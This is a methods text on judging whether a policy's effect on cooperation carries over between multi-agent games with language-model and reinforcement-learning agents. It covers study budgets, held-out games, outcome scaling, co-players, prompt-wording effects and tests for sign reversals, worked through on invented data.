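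*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for language model agents built on five text scenarios. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the contest, the designers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents later scored between ten and twenty percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation or coordination. Fixing suspected moderators in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation after seeing the results.

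A suite is still a convenience sample made by someone else. Three of the nine SocialJax games are versions of Harvest, so a plain average gives one kind of problem a third of the weight. SocialJax agents act on a grid and have no chat channel, while everything in Concordia happens in text. The designers of both suites also looked for situations in which cooperation is beneficial, so researchers will usually have to add games where the policy is expected to have no effect or do harm. Castro warns that suites built for research can reflect their designers' biases, and sees an advantage in Atari games because professionals made them for people to enjoy.

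### Dividing the budget

With a fixed number of runs, a researcher can test many games briefly or a few games thoroughly. Let a matched pair be one run with the policy and one run without it in the same game. If the games are a random sample from the range and each gets the same number of pairs, then

variance of the average effect = (between-game spread)²/G + (variance per pair)/(total number of pairs),

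where G is the number of games and the between-game spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across games. The second term depends only on the total number of pairs, however the researcher divides them. The first shrinks only when the researcher adds games.

Suppose the outcome runs from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation, the spread is 0.13, the variance per pair is 0.05, and the budget covers 120 pairs.

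| Games | Pairs per game | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.036 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.024 |

An average effect of 0.08 would be less than one standard error from zero with two games, but more than three standard errors from zero with 120 games. More runs would barely help the two-game study, because even with infinitely many, its standard error would be 0.13/√2, or 0.092.

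The purpose of running one pair per game is to learn about the whole range of games, though each pair gives almost no information about its own game. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of methods for studying child development, discusses the same idea under the name "radical randomization". Researchers run many tiny experiments that differ in their materials or setting, each too small to be informative alone, and analyse them together in one statistical model. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, followed this logic when they tested whether coding agents cope with programs rewritten into equivalent forms. For each task, they ran the agent once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They also ran it 20 times on the original, because there was only one original to measure.

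In practice, a new game often takes time to build and check. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) applies a solution from trials that randomise whole clusters of people. In the present terms, the best number of pairs per game is

n = √(variance per pair)/spread × √(cost of a new game/cost of a pair).

If setting up a game takes as many resources as running 25 pairs, n is about 8.6. A budget equivalent to 306 pairs then covers nine games with nine pairs each, giving a standard error of 0.050. With the same budget, three games could have 77 pairs each, but the standard error would rise to 0.076. Running several pairs per game also helps in estimating the spread, because with only one pair per game it is hard to tell real differences between games from noise.

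If the claim is about a specific list of games and the researcher runs all of them, the first term of the formula disappears. Nine games with 13 pairs each would give a standard error of about 0.021 for the average over those nine, but that figure would not apply to a wider range of games.

Running a few games many times is the better design when the question is about a specific game. If a company wants to know what fines will do in its own simulator, running all 120 pairs there gives a standard error of 0.020. With one pair there and 119 elsewhere, the standard error of the direct estimate is 0.22, and that estimate is nearly useless unless a model fitted to the other games predicts this one well. A precise average across games is no substitute for a precise estimate in the simulator, because the effect has a spread of 0.13 across games and could easily be far from the average in any one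 of them.

### Keeping the target games unseen

Researchers usually try several versions of a policy, with different instructions, fines or training settings, and keep the one that works best. If they choose it by its results in the target games, those games no longer provide an independent test. Choosing it by its results in the source game will make the policy look better there than it is.

Suppose a researcher tries ten policies that all have a true effect of zero, and measures each with a standard error of 0.05, which takes 20 pairs at the variance above. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best policy will appear to gain about 0.08 by luck. With 100 such policies, the apparent gain would be about 0.13. In a new target game, the chosen policy's expected effect is zero. The researcher may then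 report that it "failed to transfer", when it had no effect in the first game either.

The remedy is to run the chosen policy again in the source game and estimate its effect from the new runs alone. If the effect disappears there too, the first estimate was luck. If it persists in the source game but is absent from the target, the games do seem to differ. Reports should also give the number of versions tried, since a gain of 0.08 is much weaker evidence after ten attempts than after one.

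Part of the gain measured for a selected policy can be real. If the ten policies had true effects that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the noise, the policy with the largest measured gain would show a gain of about 0.11 on average, and half of it would be real. In *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robotics, the best of three full-length development runs scored 17 points above a single run on one set of tasks. Choosing among the three runs by a separate validation score still gave a 15-point advantage, so most of the advantage came from real differences between the runs.

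More runs reduce this kind of luck but do not stop a policy from becoming too specialised. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents in CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. The agents became too specialised to their training levels, even when the training set was surprisingly large. Such an agent performs well on the levels it has practised, so running it on those levels again will not reveal the problem.

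Using separate games for tuning and testing is an old practice. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, used five games for tuning and another 50 for testing, drawn at random from 123 suitable ones. Castro reports that this separation has since become less common and that many papers tune and test on the same games.

The Concordia contest kept its test scenarios hidden. Twenty-five teams submitted agents after practising on public scenarios, and several participants reported markedly higher scores in practice than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. That is plausible, but the final scenarios also added new co-players, some of them uncooperative, and may have been harder. Running an untuned baseline agent in both phases would help separate these explanations. If its score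 fell just as much, difficulty would explain the drop.

The hidden scenarios should also match the level of the claim. Those in the contest changed the time, place and number of players but kept the same five basic situations, so they test transfer to new versions of a familiar game. A claim about a family requires held-out games from across its parameter ranges, and a claim that extends beyond one family requires kinds of game not used in tuning. If a researcher revises the policy after seeing results from a held-out game, that game has become part of the tuning, and the revised policy must be tested on a new held-out game.

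## Making results from different games comparable

Suppose a policy raises earnings by 2 points per player in the source game and by 6 in the target game. The policy may work better in the target game, or that game may award more points for the same behaviour. The two studies may also differ in their co-players, the wording of their instructions and what the researcher counts as one observation. Any of these can create a difference between the measured effects or hide a real one.

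### A common outcome

Suppose two public goods games differ only in the multiplier M, which is 2 in one and 4 in the other. Each player starts with 10 points, and a policy raises the average contribution from 4 points to 6 in both games. Each extra point contributed adds M − 1 points to the group's earnings, so earnings rise by 2 points per player when M is 2 and by 6 when M is 4, even though contributions rise by the same amount.

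One remedy is to divide the group's earnings by what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything. Alsobay and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10 points. Full cooperation would have earned each player 20 points when M is 2 and 40 when M is 4, so this raw efficiency is 0.5 in one game and 0.25 in the other for identical behaviour. They therefore use *normalised efficiency*:

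normalised efficiency = (earnings − earnings under full defection) / (earnings under full cooperation − earnings under full defection).

In both games, full defection now scores 0, full cooperation scores 1, and the policy raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6. Fines can push a group's score below 0 because they destroy points, and rewards can push it above 1.

Averages across games and claims about size transfer need a common scale like this one, but claims about sign transfer usually don't, because rescaling keeps the sign of an effect when full cooperation earns more than full defection. When full cooperation earns less, rescaling reverses the sign. In the test game with M = 0.5 suggested earlier, a player with 10 points ends with 10 under full defection and 5 under full cooperation. If fines raise contributions from nothing to half, earnings fall from 10 to 7.5, but normalised efficiency rises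 from 0 to 0.5. Normalised efficiency is also unstable when M is just above 1. Fines that destroy 1 point per player lower it by 0.1 when M is 2, but by 1.0 when M is 1.1. Researchers should therefore report plain earnings as well.

Some games have no suitable benchmarks. In a zero-sum game, total earnings are always zero (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022, *Melting Pot 2.0*), so no policy can change them. In a grid game such as Gathering, both benchmarks would depend on which trained agents are chosen to represent cooperation and defection, just as an empirical payoff matrix does.

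Even with a common scale, the researcher has to choose what to measure. The table gives three possible results of the three-player game with one point each and M = 1.5. In the last row, the players also fine one another and lose 1 point in total, split evenly among them.

| | Share contributed | Total earnings | Normalised efficiency | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
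| Two contribute | 67% | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| All contribute, with fines | 100% | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

A researcher who measures cooperation in the source game and earnings in the target game could report a reversal even if the two games are the same, because a policy can raise one measure while lowering the other. If a policy gets two of three players to contribute where none did before, cooperation and earnings rise but the group becomes less equal. If fines then get the third player to contribute, cooperation and equality rise but earnings fall. Similarly, when Alsobay and colleagues allowed punishment among human players, average contributions rose from 73% to 80% while normalised efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

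"Cooperation" also needs a definition in each game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, two copies of a language model play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties as outcomes. Cooperation means choosing Option B, which brings a penalty of 2 if the other player also chooses it and 10 if not. Option A brings 0 or 6 in the same two cases. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would always choose Option B, since 2 beats 0 and 10 beats 6, and would be recorded as fully cooperative. The Chinese and Arabic prompts could cause this mistake because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Two of the five models, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20, chose Option B more often when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at every payoff scale. Misreading the penalties would produce that pattern, but the experiment can't show whether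 that was the cause.

Unreadable replies can also distort the measure. In the same experiment, the software recorded defection whenever it couldn't interpret a model's answer after three attempts. A policy that makes answers longer and harder to parse would then appear to reduce cooperation. The researchers limited this problem by requiring that no more than 2% of decisions be recorded this way.

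### Who else is playing

Changing the co-players can reverse a policy's effect even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. One example uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The policy cooperates in every round, and the baseline defects in every round.

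| Co-player | Effect on the agent's own earnings per round | Effect on the pair's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that follows the same policy | +2 | +2 |
| Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move | +1.6 | +1.85 |
| A program that moves at random | −1.5 | +1 |
| A program that always cooperates | −2 | +0.5 |
| A program that always defects | −1 | +1.5 |

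The policy raises the pair's average earnings with every co-player, but it raises the agent's own earnings only when the co-player is a copy or Tit-for-Tat. If one study tests the policy among copies, another tests it against programs that ignore what the agent does, and both report the agent's own earnings, their results will have opposite signs.

Copies are the right co-players when one organisation controls all the agents and would give them all the policy. If only some agents will adopt it, the test needs groups that mix agents with and without the policy. Fixed programs are easy for other researchers to reproduce, but tests that use them can't measure how learning agents would adapt to the policy.

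Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent grid games from DeepMind, has a standard procedure for testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, and its second version has more than 50 games and 250 tests.

1. The researcher picks a *substrate*, meaning a game without its players: the map, the objects and the rules.
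2. The researcher trains agents in that substrate, by any method and for any length of time. They form the *focal population*.
3. The designers of the suite supply a *background population*, a set of other agents for the same substrate. The focal agents never meet them during training.
4. A *scenario* combines the substrate with this background population. Focal agents fill some of the places and background agents fill the rest. The focal agents can't learn any further during the test.
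5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

In an eight-player game, a scenario might have six focal agents and two background agents. Melting Pot calls this resident mode, and it tests whether an established group can cope with a few strangers. A scenario with two focal agents and six background agents is in visitor mode, which can test whether newcomers pick up the majority's conventions. The 2021 version also has a universalisation mode, in which copies of a single focal agent fill every place.

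A high Melting Pot score shows that agents can handle new partners in a familiar game, but not that they can handle a new game. Agapiou and colleagues say the procedure assumes that agents already know the substrate. A trained strategy often can't run in another substrate, because the agent's observations and available actions may differ. Researchers can try the same training method in many substrates if they train new agents in each. Melting Pot can therefore test whether the effect of a training method carries over between games, but not whether a particular trained agent does.

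New partners can also change which training method looks best. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Researchers can separate the effect of new partners from the effect of a new game with a factorial design, which tests old and new partners in both games.

The score leaves out the background agents' rewards, so focal agents can raise their score by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' average reward and how equally rewards are shared among them.

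### Wording, format and familiar numbers

Moving language-model agents to a new game always requires new instructions. If a policy has a different effect there, a researcher has to rule out the wording as the cause before attributing the difference to the game. Several studies from 2026 show how much the wording can matter.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. They gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who looks for exploitable patterns and tries to maximise its long-term payoff, but wrote it as short prose, a bulleted list or a table. In separate tests, they described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history of play as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. They ran each version 30 times. The table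 below shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other.

| Model | Format of the persona | Description of the game | Presentation of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written in bullet points. The two texts also differ slightly in wording, so layout may not explain the whole drop, but few researchers would expect either difference to matter. Changing how the history was presented changed Gemini's cooperation rate by 13.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and GPT-5.2's by 6.2 points, which was. A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence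 that presentation doesn't matter.

Ye and colleagues also ran each version against four fixed programs: Tit-for-Tat, one that moves at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They averaged the absolute changes in cooperation across the four programs. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation by 27.1 points against the programs, but by 75.2 points between two copies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reacted more strongly when playing a copy, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 reacted less. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to a table changed cooperation by 58.9 points against the programs, but by only 1.2 points between copies. A researcher who tested the wording only against fixed programs would therefore wrongly conclude that the table mattered more than the bullets in groups of copies.

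The prompts may explain some of that contrast. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the prose persona when playing the program that always cooperates. Each round against that program pays either 3 or 5, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time, including in the first round. Yet two such agents playing each other cooperated about 97% of the time. In the first round, an agent has no history to help it tell a program from a copy of itself, so if both papers describe the same set-up, the prompts for the two kinds of opponent probably differed.

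The size of the payoffs also affects how often LLM agents cooperate, although rescaling them leaves the game formally the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every payoff by each of ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, across 10,000 games in all. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27.4% to 91.0% across the scales, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37.1% to 45.2%.

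The scale of the penalties even reversed the effect of an instruction. When no penalty was above 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents told "You are cooperative" cooperated 22.2 points less than agents told "You are selfish". At larger scales, they cooperated 20.7 points more. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference went from −45.6 to +22.4 points. A researcher who used small numbers in one game and large numbers in another would see the effect reverse even if the games were otherwise identical. The experiment doesn't show whether the models react to the size of the numbers or to the decimal notation.

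Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, found that changing only the format of a prompt could reverse the effect of a change in context. In their scenario, an agent manages emergency supplies at one hospital and decides whether to send a batch to another, with payoffs that form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The hospitals share a regional supply arrangement in one version and have separate arrangements in the other. The reversal occurred in GPT-5.6 Terra when the prompt also included some general background about the manager's job. The shared arrangement lowered the model's probability of sending supplies by 43.8 percentage points when the prompt used bullets, but raised it by 41.0 points when the prompt used a table.

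Across all four formats, the average effect was −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −10.8 to 7.1. The interval covers only variation between repeated calls with the same prompts. The effects in the four formats have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so if the formats are a sample of the ways someone might write the prompt, the standard error of the average is about 17 points. This small pilot had ten calls per version and no independent check that the formats meant the same thing, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

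Adding even irrelevant text to a prompt can change a model's behavior, so a prompt without the policy is a poor baseline. When Greiche and colleagues added three sentences about routine inventory records to one table-format prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's probability of sending supplies fell from 94.8% to 0.4%. A better baseline replaces the policy with irrelevant text of similar length and format.

A model may also recognise a famous game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game or mentions prison in its prompts, and it labels the actions blue and yellow. This removes the most obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the payoffs.

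A researcher can measure the effects of wording, though not remove them all, by writing several versions of each game's instructions and running every version with and without the policy. If the policy's effect varies as much between versions of one game as it does between games, the researcher has no good reason to attribute the difference between games to the games themselves. This doesn't have to take more runs, because 20 matched pairs per game can cover 20 versions once each instead of one version 20 times.

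Greiche and colleagues look for *selective robustness*, meaning that behaviour should stay the same when only the presentation changes, and should shift in a direction predicted beforehand when something relevant to the decision changes. They require both because an agent that always defects would pass any test of stability across wordings alone.

### What counts as one observation

A large simulation can produce thousands of decisions and still contain little independent evidence, because agents in the same run influence one another. If a run has m agents and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is ρ, then for estimating an average the run is worth

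m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more agents barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 100 agents are worth only about 17. An analyst who treats 100 agents with a correlation of 0.5 as independent will report a standard error about seven times too small.

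The simplest safeguard is to reduce each run to one number, such as average earnings, and count it as one observation. In a simulated social network with 100 agents, Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and counted 30 observations per condition, not 3,000.

Runs can also be related to one another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* analyzes 200,000 decisions by 20,000 players in 10,000 games. The main analysis treats each game as one unit, but the games form only 1,000 matched sets, because the researchers repeated each game at all ten payoff scales with the same personas and the same requested random seeds. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main tests with each set as one unit.

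When the policy is a training method, each independent repetition has to repeat the training. Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent three times in each substrate. Thousands of test episodes would measure those agents precisely but would still give only three observations of what the training method produces.

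## Telling a real reversal from noise

Estimates from two games can have opposite signs by chance, even when the policy helps in both. Suppose a policy raises normalised efficiency by 0.05 in every game, and a researcher estimates the effect in each with a standard error of 0.05. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of being negative. With two games, the estimates have opposite signs 27% of the time. With six games, there is a 65% chance that at least one estimate is negative.

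The following data set is invented. A researcher tests fines in six games, with 20 matched pairs of runs in each. The fine, the baseline without fines and the outcome measure, normalised efficiency, are the same in every game. The variance per pair is 0.05, as in the earlier budget, so 20 pairs give a standard error of 0.05. The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error.

| Game | Estimated effect | z-score | 95% interval |
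|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | 4.0 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| B | +0.15 | 3.0 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| C | +0.12 | 2.4 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| D | +0.05 | 1.0 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| E | −0.04 | −0.8 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| F | −0.18 | −3.6 | −0.28 to −0.08 |

### A significant average and a large spread

The average of the six effects is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05/√6, or 0.020. That gives a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of .014. Because this standard error covers only the noise within each game, the test applies only to the average over these six games and does not establish a general benefit.

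For a wider claim, the researcher needs to know whether the true effects differ between games. The usual statistic is

Q = Σ (effect − average effect)² / (standard error)².

Here Q is 0.0984/0.0025, or 39.4. If all six games had the same true effect, Q would average 5, the number of games minus one (its *degrees of freedom*). It would reach 39.4 only about twice in ten million repetitions, so the true effects almost certainly differ.

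A large Q does not show that the effects differ in sign, because adding 0.20 to all six estimates would make them all positive without changing Q.

Researchers often convert Q into I², the estimated share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences rather than noise:

I² = (Q − degrees of freedom)/Q = (39.4 − 5)/39.4 = 87%.

I² depends on the number of runs as well as on the games, so it is a poor measure of how much a policy's effect varies. If the true differences stayed the same, I² would be about 63% with 5 pairs per game and 96% with 80. The between-game spread is a better measure because it is on the same scale as the effects. The variance of the six estimates is 0.0197, of which noise accounts for 0.0025. The remaining 0.0172 is the estimated variance of the true effects, and its square root, 0.13, is the spread.

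### The interval for a new game

If the six games are a sample from a wider range, the standard error of the average has to include the spread of effects across games, which raises it from 0.020 to 0.057. With six games, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 rather than 1.96, so the interval for the average effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.20. Because this interval includes zero, the general benefit is no longer clear.

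Even this interval is about the wrong quantity for someone who wants to use fines in a seventh game. They will get the effect in that game, not the average over the range. The *prediction interval* covers both the uncertainty about the average and the variation of single games around it:

average ± t × √(spread² + (standard error of the average)²).

The square root is √(0.0172 + 0.0033), or 0.143. By convention, t has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are games, because both the average and the spread are estimated from the data. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78, and the interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.45. Fines could lower cooperation in the seventh game by about a third of the gap between full defection and full cooperation, or raise it by nearly half of that gap.

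With enough games, the interval for the average would narrow to a point, but the prediction interval would stay wide. Even if the researcher knew that the average was 0.05 and the spread 0.13, the prediction interval would run from −0.21 to 0.31. Running the same six games indefinitely would barely change the current prediction interval, giving −0.34 to 0.44. To predict much better, the researcher has to find features of the games that explain the spread.

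The prediction interval also depends on two assumptions: that the new game comes from the same range of games as the six, and that the true effects follow a roughly normal distribution. If the researcher picked the games by hand, the first is a matter of judgement. Six games are too few to check the second well.

Applied to the same figures, the formula used earlier for Vivalt's data gives a probability of Φ(0.05/0.13), or about 65%, that the true effect in a new game is also positive. Allowing for the uncertainty in the average lowers this to about 63%. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, proposed a similar calculation for clinical trials with several subgroups of patients. They divide the spread of the effects by the average effect, and suggest that the average becomes a doubtful summary when this ratio exceeds 0.5, the level at which about 2% of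 subgroups should have a negative effect. The ratio for the six games is 2.6, though the exact value deserves little weight because the ratio is unstable when the average is close to zero.

### The Gail and Simon test

None of this proves that fines do harm in any game. A direct test comes from medicine, where a *qualitative interaction* means that a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Gail and Simon (1985) developed a test for this in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, and it is the most widely used test, according to *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020). The null hypothesis is that no two of the six true effects have opposite signs.

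1. Square the z-scores of the positive effects and add them up: 16 + 9 + 5.76 + 1 = 31.8.
2. Do the same for the negative effects: 0.64 + 12.96 = 13.6.
3. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which is 7.48 for six games at the 5% level.

Since 13.6 is above 7.48, the researcher can conclude that fines help in at least one game and harm in at least one other. The smaller sum measures how far the six estimates are from agreeing in direction. The smallest change that would make them agree is moving E and F up to zero, and 13.6 is the squared length of that move in standard errors.

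The critical value has to protect against the case in which noise is most likely to look like a reversal. In that case, one game has a huge benefit and the other five have no effect at all. Each of the five estimates is then as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of negative ones, h, behaves like the number of heads in five coin flips. The sum of h squared z-scores follows the chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. For k games and a smaller sum S, the p-value is therefore

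p = Σ C(k − 1, h) × (1/2)^(k − 1) × P(χ²_h > S), with h running from 1 to k − 1,

where C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h games from k − 1. For the invented data:

| Negative estimates among the five (h) | Chance of that number | Chance that their sum exceeds 13.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/32 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 10/32 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 10/32 | 0.0035 |
| 4 | 5/32 | 0.0087 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.0184 |

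Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives p = .0034. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* includes the formula as a short R function. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* also describes one-sided versions of the test, which suit a claim that a policy never does harm. For that claim, the null hypothesis is that all six effects are zero or positive, and the p-value is about .006.

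With only two games, the formula reduces to checking that the estimates have opposite signs and that both z-scores exceed 1.64 in absolute value. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend this rule for independent estimates and show that it detects more reversals than a common alternative that requires 1.96 in both games, without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. A researcher who has run six games can't apply the rule to just the highest and lowest results, because the extremes of six noisy estimates are further apart than two estimates chosen in advance.

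The formula assumes that the estimates are independent. That is reasonable when each game has its own runs, but not when a researcher fine-tunes one language model and tests it in all six games, because the same random variation in training then affects every estimate. Kim (2026), in *Testing Sign Agreement*, provides tests that allow for such correlation with any fixed number of effects. Kim applies them to the effect of American unilateral divorce laws on divorce rates over eight periods after the reforms and finds evidence that the effect changed sign. The same tests would suit a policy that may help in early rounds of a game and harm in later ones, since both estimates come from the same runs.

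Miller and colleagues show that one resampling test for a reversal can have a false-alarm rate anywhere between 0 and 1 when the two estimated effects are correlated. In this test, a researcher multiplies the two estimates in each of many resampled data sets and reports a reversal if the product is nearly always negative.

Gail and Simon's own medical data show that a borderline result can depend on both the test and the measure of effect. In four subgroups of patients, the treatments' effects on the share free of disease after three years were +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points. Gail and Simon's test gives p = .0877 for these figures, while a later test that *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies to them gives .0403. Boos and colleagues also list the trial's effects as logarithms of relative hazards, which compare how quickly events occur in the two treatment groups.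 With those figures, the Gail and Simon formula gives about .03. A result that is significant at the 5% level only with one test or one measure is weak evidence of a reversal. The invented data are less sensitive to these choices, because the effect in game F is 3.6 standard errors below zero.

### How large a reversal has to be

A non-significant result on the Gail and Simon test is poor evidence that the sign carries over, because the test often misses real reversals. Boos and colleagues consider a trial in ten medical centres that is large enough for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. The treatment helps by 1.5 times the average effect in eight centres and harms by as much as the average effect in the other two. The chance of detecting the opposite signs is then at most 35%. In one of their simulations with five subgroups, standard tests detected the average effect in 94% of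 trials and differences between the subgroups in 77%, but the Gail and Simon test detected opposite signs in only 4%.

The test does worst when effects are small. In the two-game version, Miller and colleagues calculate that if both true effects are zero, the test signals a reversal only 0.5% of the time rather than the nominal 5%. It is almost as unlikely to detect a real reversal in which one effect is slightly positive and the other slightly negative.

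Suppose that, in the invented games, fines clearly help in five and truly lower normalised efficiency by 0.10 in the sixth. A single negative estimate has to be at least 2.73 (√7.48) standard errors below zero to count as a reversal. With 20 pairs in the sixth game, the estimate has only about a 23% chance of falling that far below zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 pairs. If a harm of 0.10 would matter to the people who plan to use the policy, 20 pairs are too few to rule it out.

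A large reversal may also be exaggerated. Selecting the lowest of six estimates tends to overstate harm, just as selecting the best of several policies tends to overstate benefit. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated average and spread, the best guess for game F is −0.15 rather than −0.18. A fresh set of runs in game F would again correct for this selection.

### Counting the games with a benefit

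The *partial conjunction test* can support the claim that a policy helps in at least r of K games. This is more useful than knowing only that the sign of its effect differs between some of them, because it indicates roughly how often the policy helps. Egami and Hartman (2022) use the test in *Elements of External Validity* to judge whether the sign of an effect generalises across populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

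The researcher first computes a one-sided p-value for a benefit in each of the K games and sorts them from smallest to largest. In the simplest version, which uses the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, the p-value for a benefit in at least r games is the r-th smallest one multiplied by K − r + 1. If the result is below the value for a smaller r, the researcher uses that larger value instead, and sets any value above 1 to 1.

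| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fines help in at least 1 game | 6 × 0.00003 | .0002 |
| Fines help in at least 2 games | 5 × 0.00135 | .007 |
| Fines help in at least 3 games | 4 × 0.0082 | .033 |
| Fines help in at least 4 games | 3 × 0.159 | .48 |

The multiplier is four because the test has to rule out the possibility that fines help in at most two games. If that were true, at least four games would have no benefit, and the third-smallest p-value could be tiny only if at least one of those four produced a tiny p-value by chance. The correction allows for those four opportunities.

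The data therefore support a benefit in at least three of the six games. The same calculation for harm gives a p-value of 6 × 0.00016, or about .001, for at least one game and 1 for at least two, so the data support harm in at least one game. The researcher can report both findings, but neither implies that fines have no effect in games D and E.

When the games have separate runs, Egami and Hartman also allow a version based on Fisher's method of combining p-values. It drops the r − 1 smallest p-values and combines all the rest:

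p = P(χ² with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom ≥ −2 Σ ln p_i).

With this version, the p-value for a benefit in at least three games rises to .088, so the data support only two. The p-value for harm in at least one game is .051, just above the usual threshold. Fisher's method works well when many games each show a weak effect in the same direction. Here it does worse because the games with opposite effects add almost nothing to the sum but still raise the value the sum has to reach. A researcher who computed both versions and reported the more favourable one would understate the chance of error, so the plan written before the runs should state which version will be used.

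Estimates that all have the same sign can also be too uncertain to show that the effect has that sign. Egami and Hartman reanalysed a field experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2016), in which canvassers in Miami talked to voters at their doors to reduce prejudice against transgender people. One outcome was support for a local anti-discrimination law, measured before voters saw a hostile advertisement, straight after it, and in a later survey. Among participants, the effect was positive and significant all three times. When Egami and Hartman weighted the sample to resemble all registered voters in the county, the estimates were still positive, but the test no longer supported a benefit at any of the three times.

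The counts describe the games the researcher ran. "At least three of six" implies at least a 50% chance of a benefit in a new game only if the six are a random sample, and even then the uncertainty is large. The prediction interval is more relevant for a particular new game.

### Opposite signs that come from the study design

These calculations all assume that the six estimates measure the same thing. Slough and Tyson divide the difference between two studies' estimates into three parts: noise, a real difference between the settings, and the effect of a mismatch in the policy, baseline or outcome measure. No statistical test can separate the last two parts.

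Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fine of f points has an effect of 0.20f − 0.05f² in every game, because moderate fines deter free-riding but large ones mostly destroy earnings. A researcher who tries a fine of 2 in one game finds an effect of +0.20, and another who tries a fine of 5 in a second game finds −0.25. With enough runs, both results will be highly significant, and the Gail and Simon test will indicate a reversal, even though the results differ only because the researchers chose different fines. Using different fines can also hide a real reversal, if each researcher happens to choose a fine that works in their own game.

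Slough and Tyson prove that, in their framework, adding studies with unmatched designs can make this problem larger but never smaller. More studies average out noise, but each new design adds another chance of finding an opposite sign for reasons unrelated to the setting. A review of thirty papers on fines, each with its own fine, baseline and outcome, can therefore be worse evidence about transfer than six matched games. Matching the fines means keeping them in proportion to each game's payoffs.

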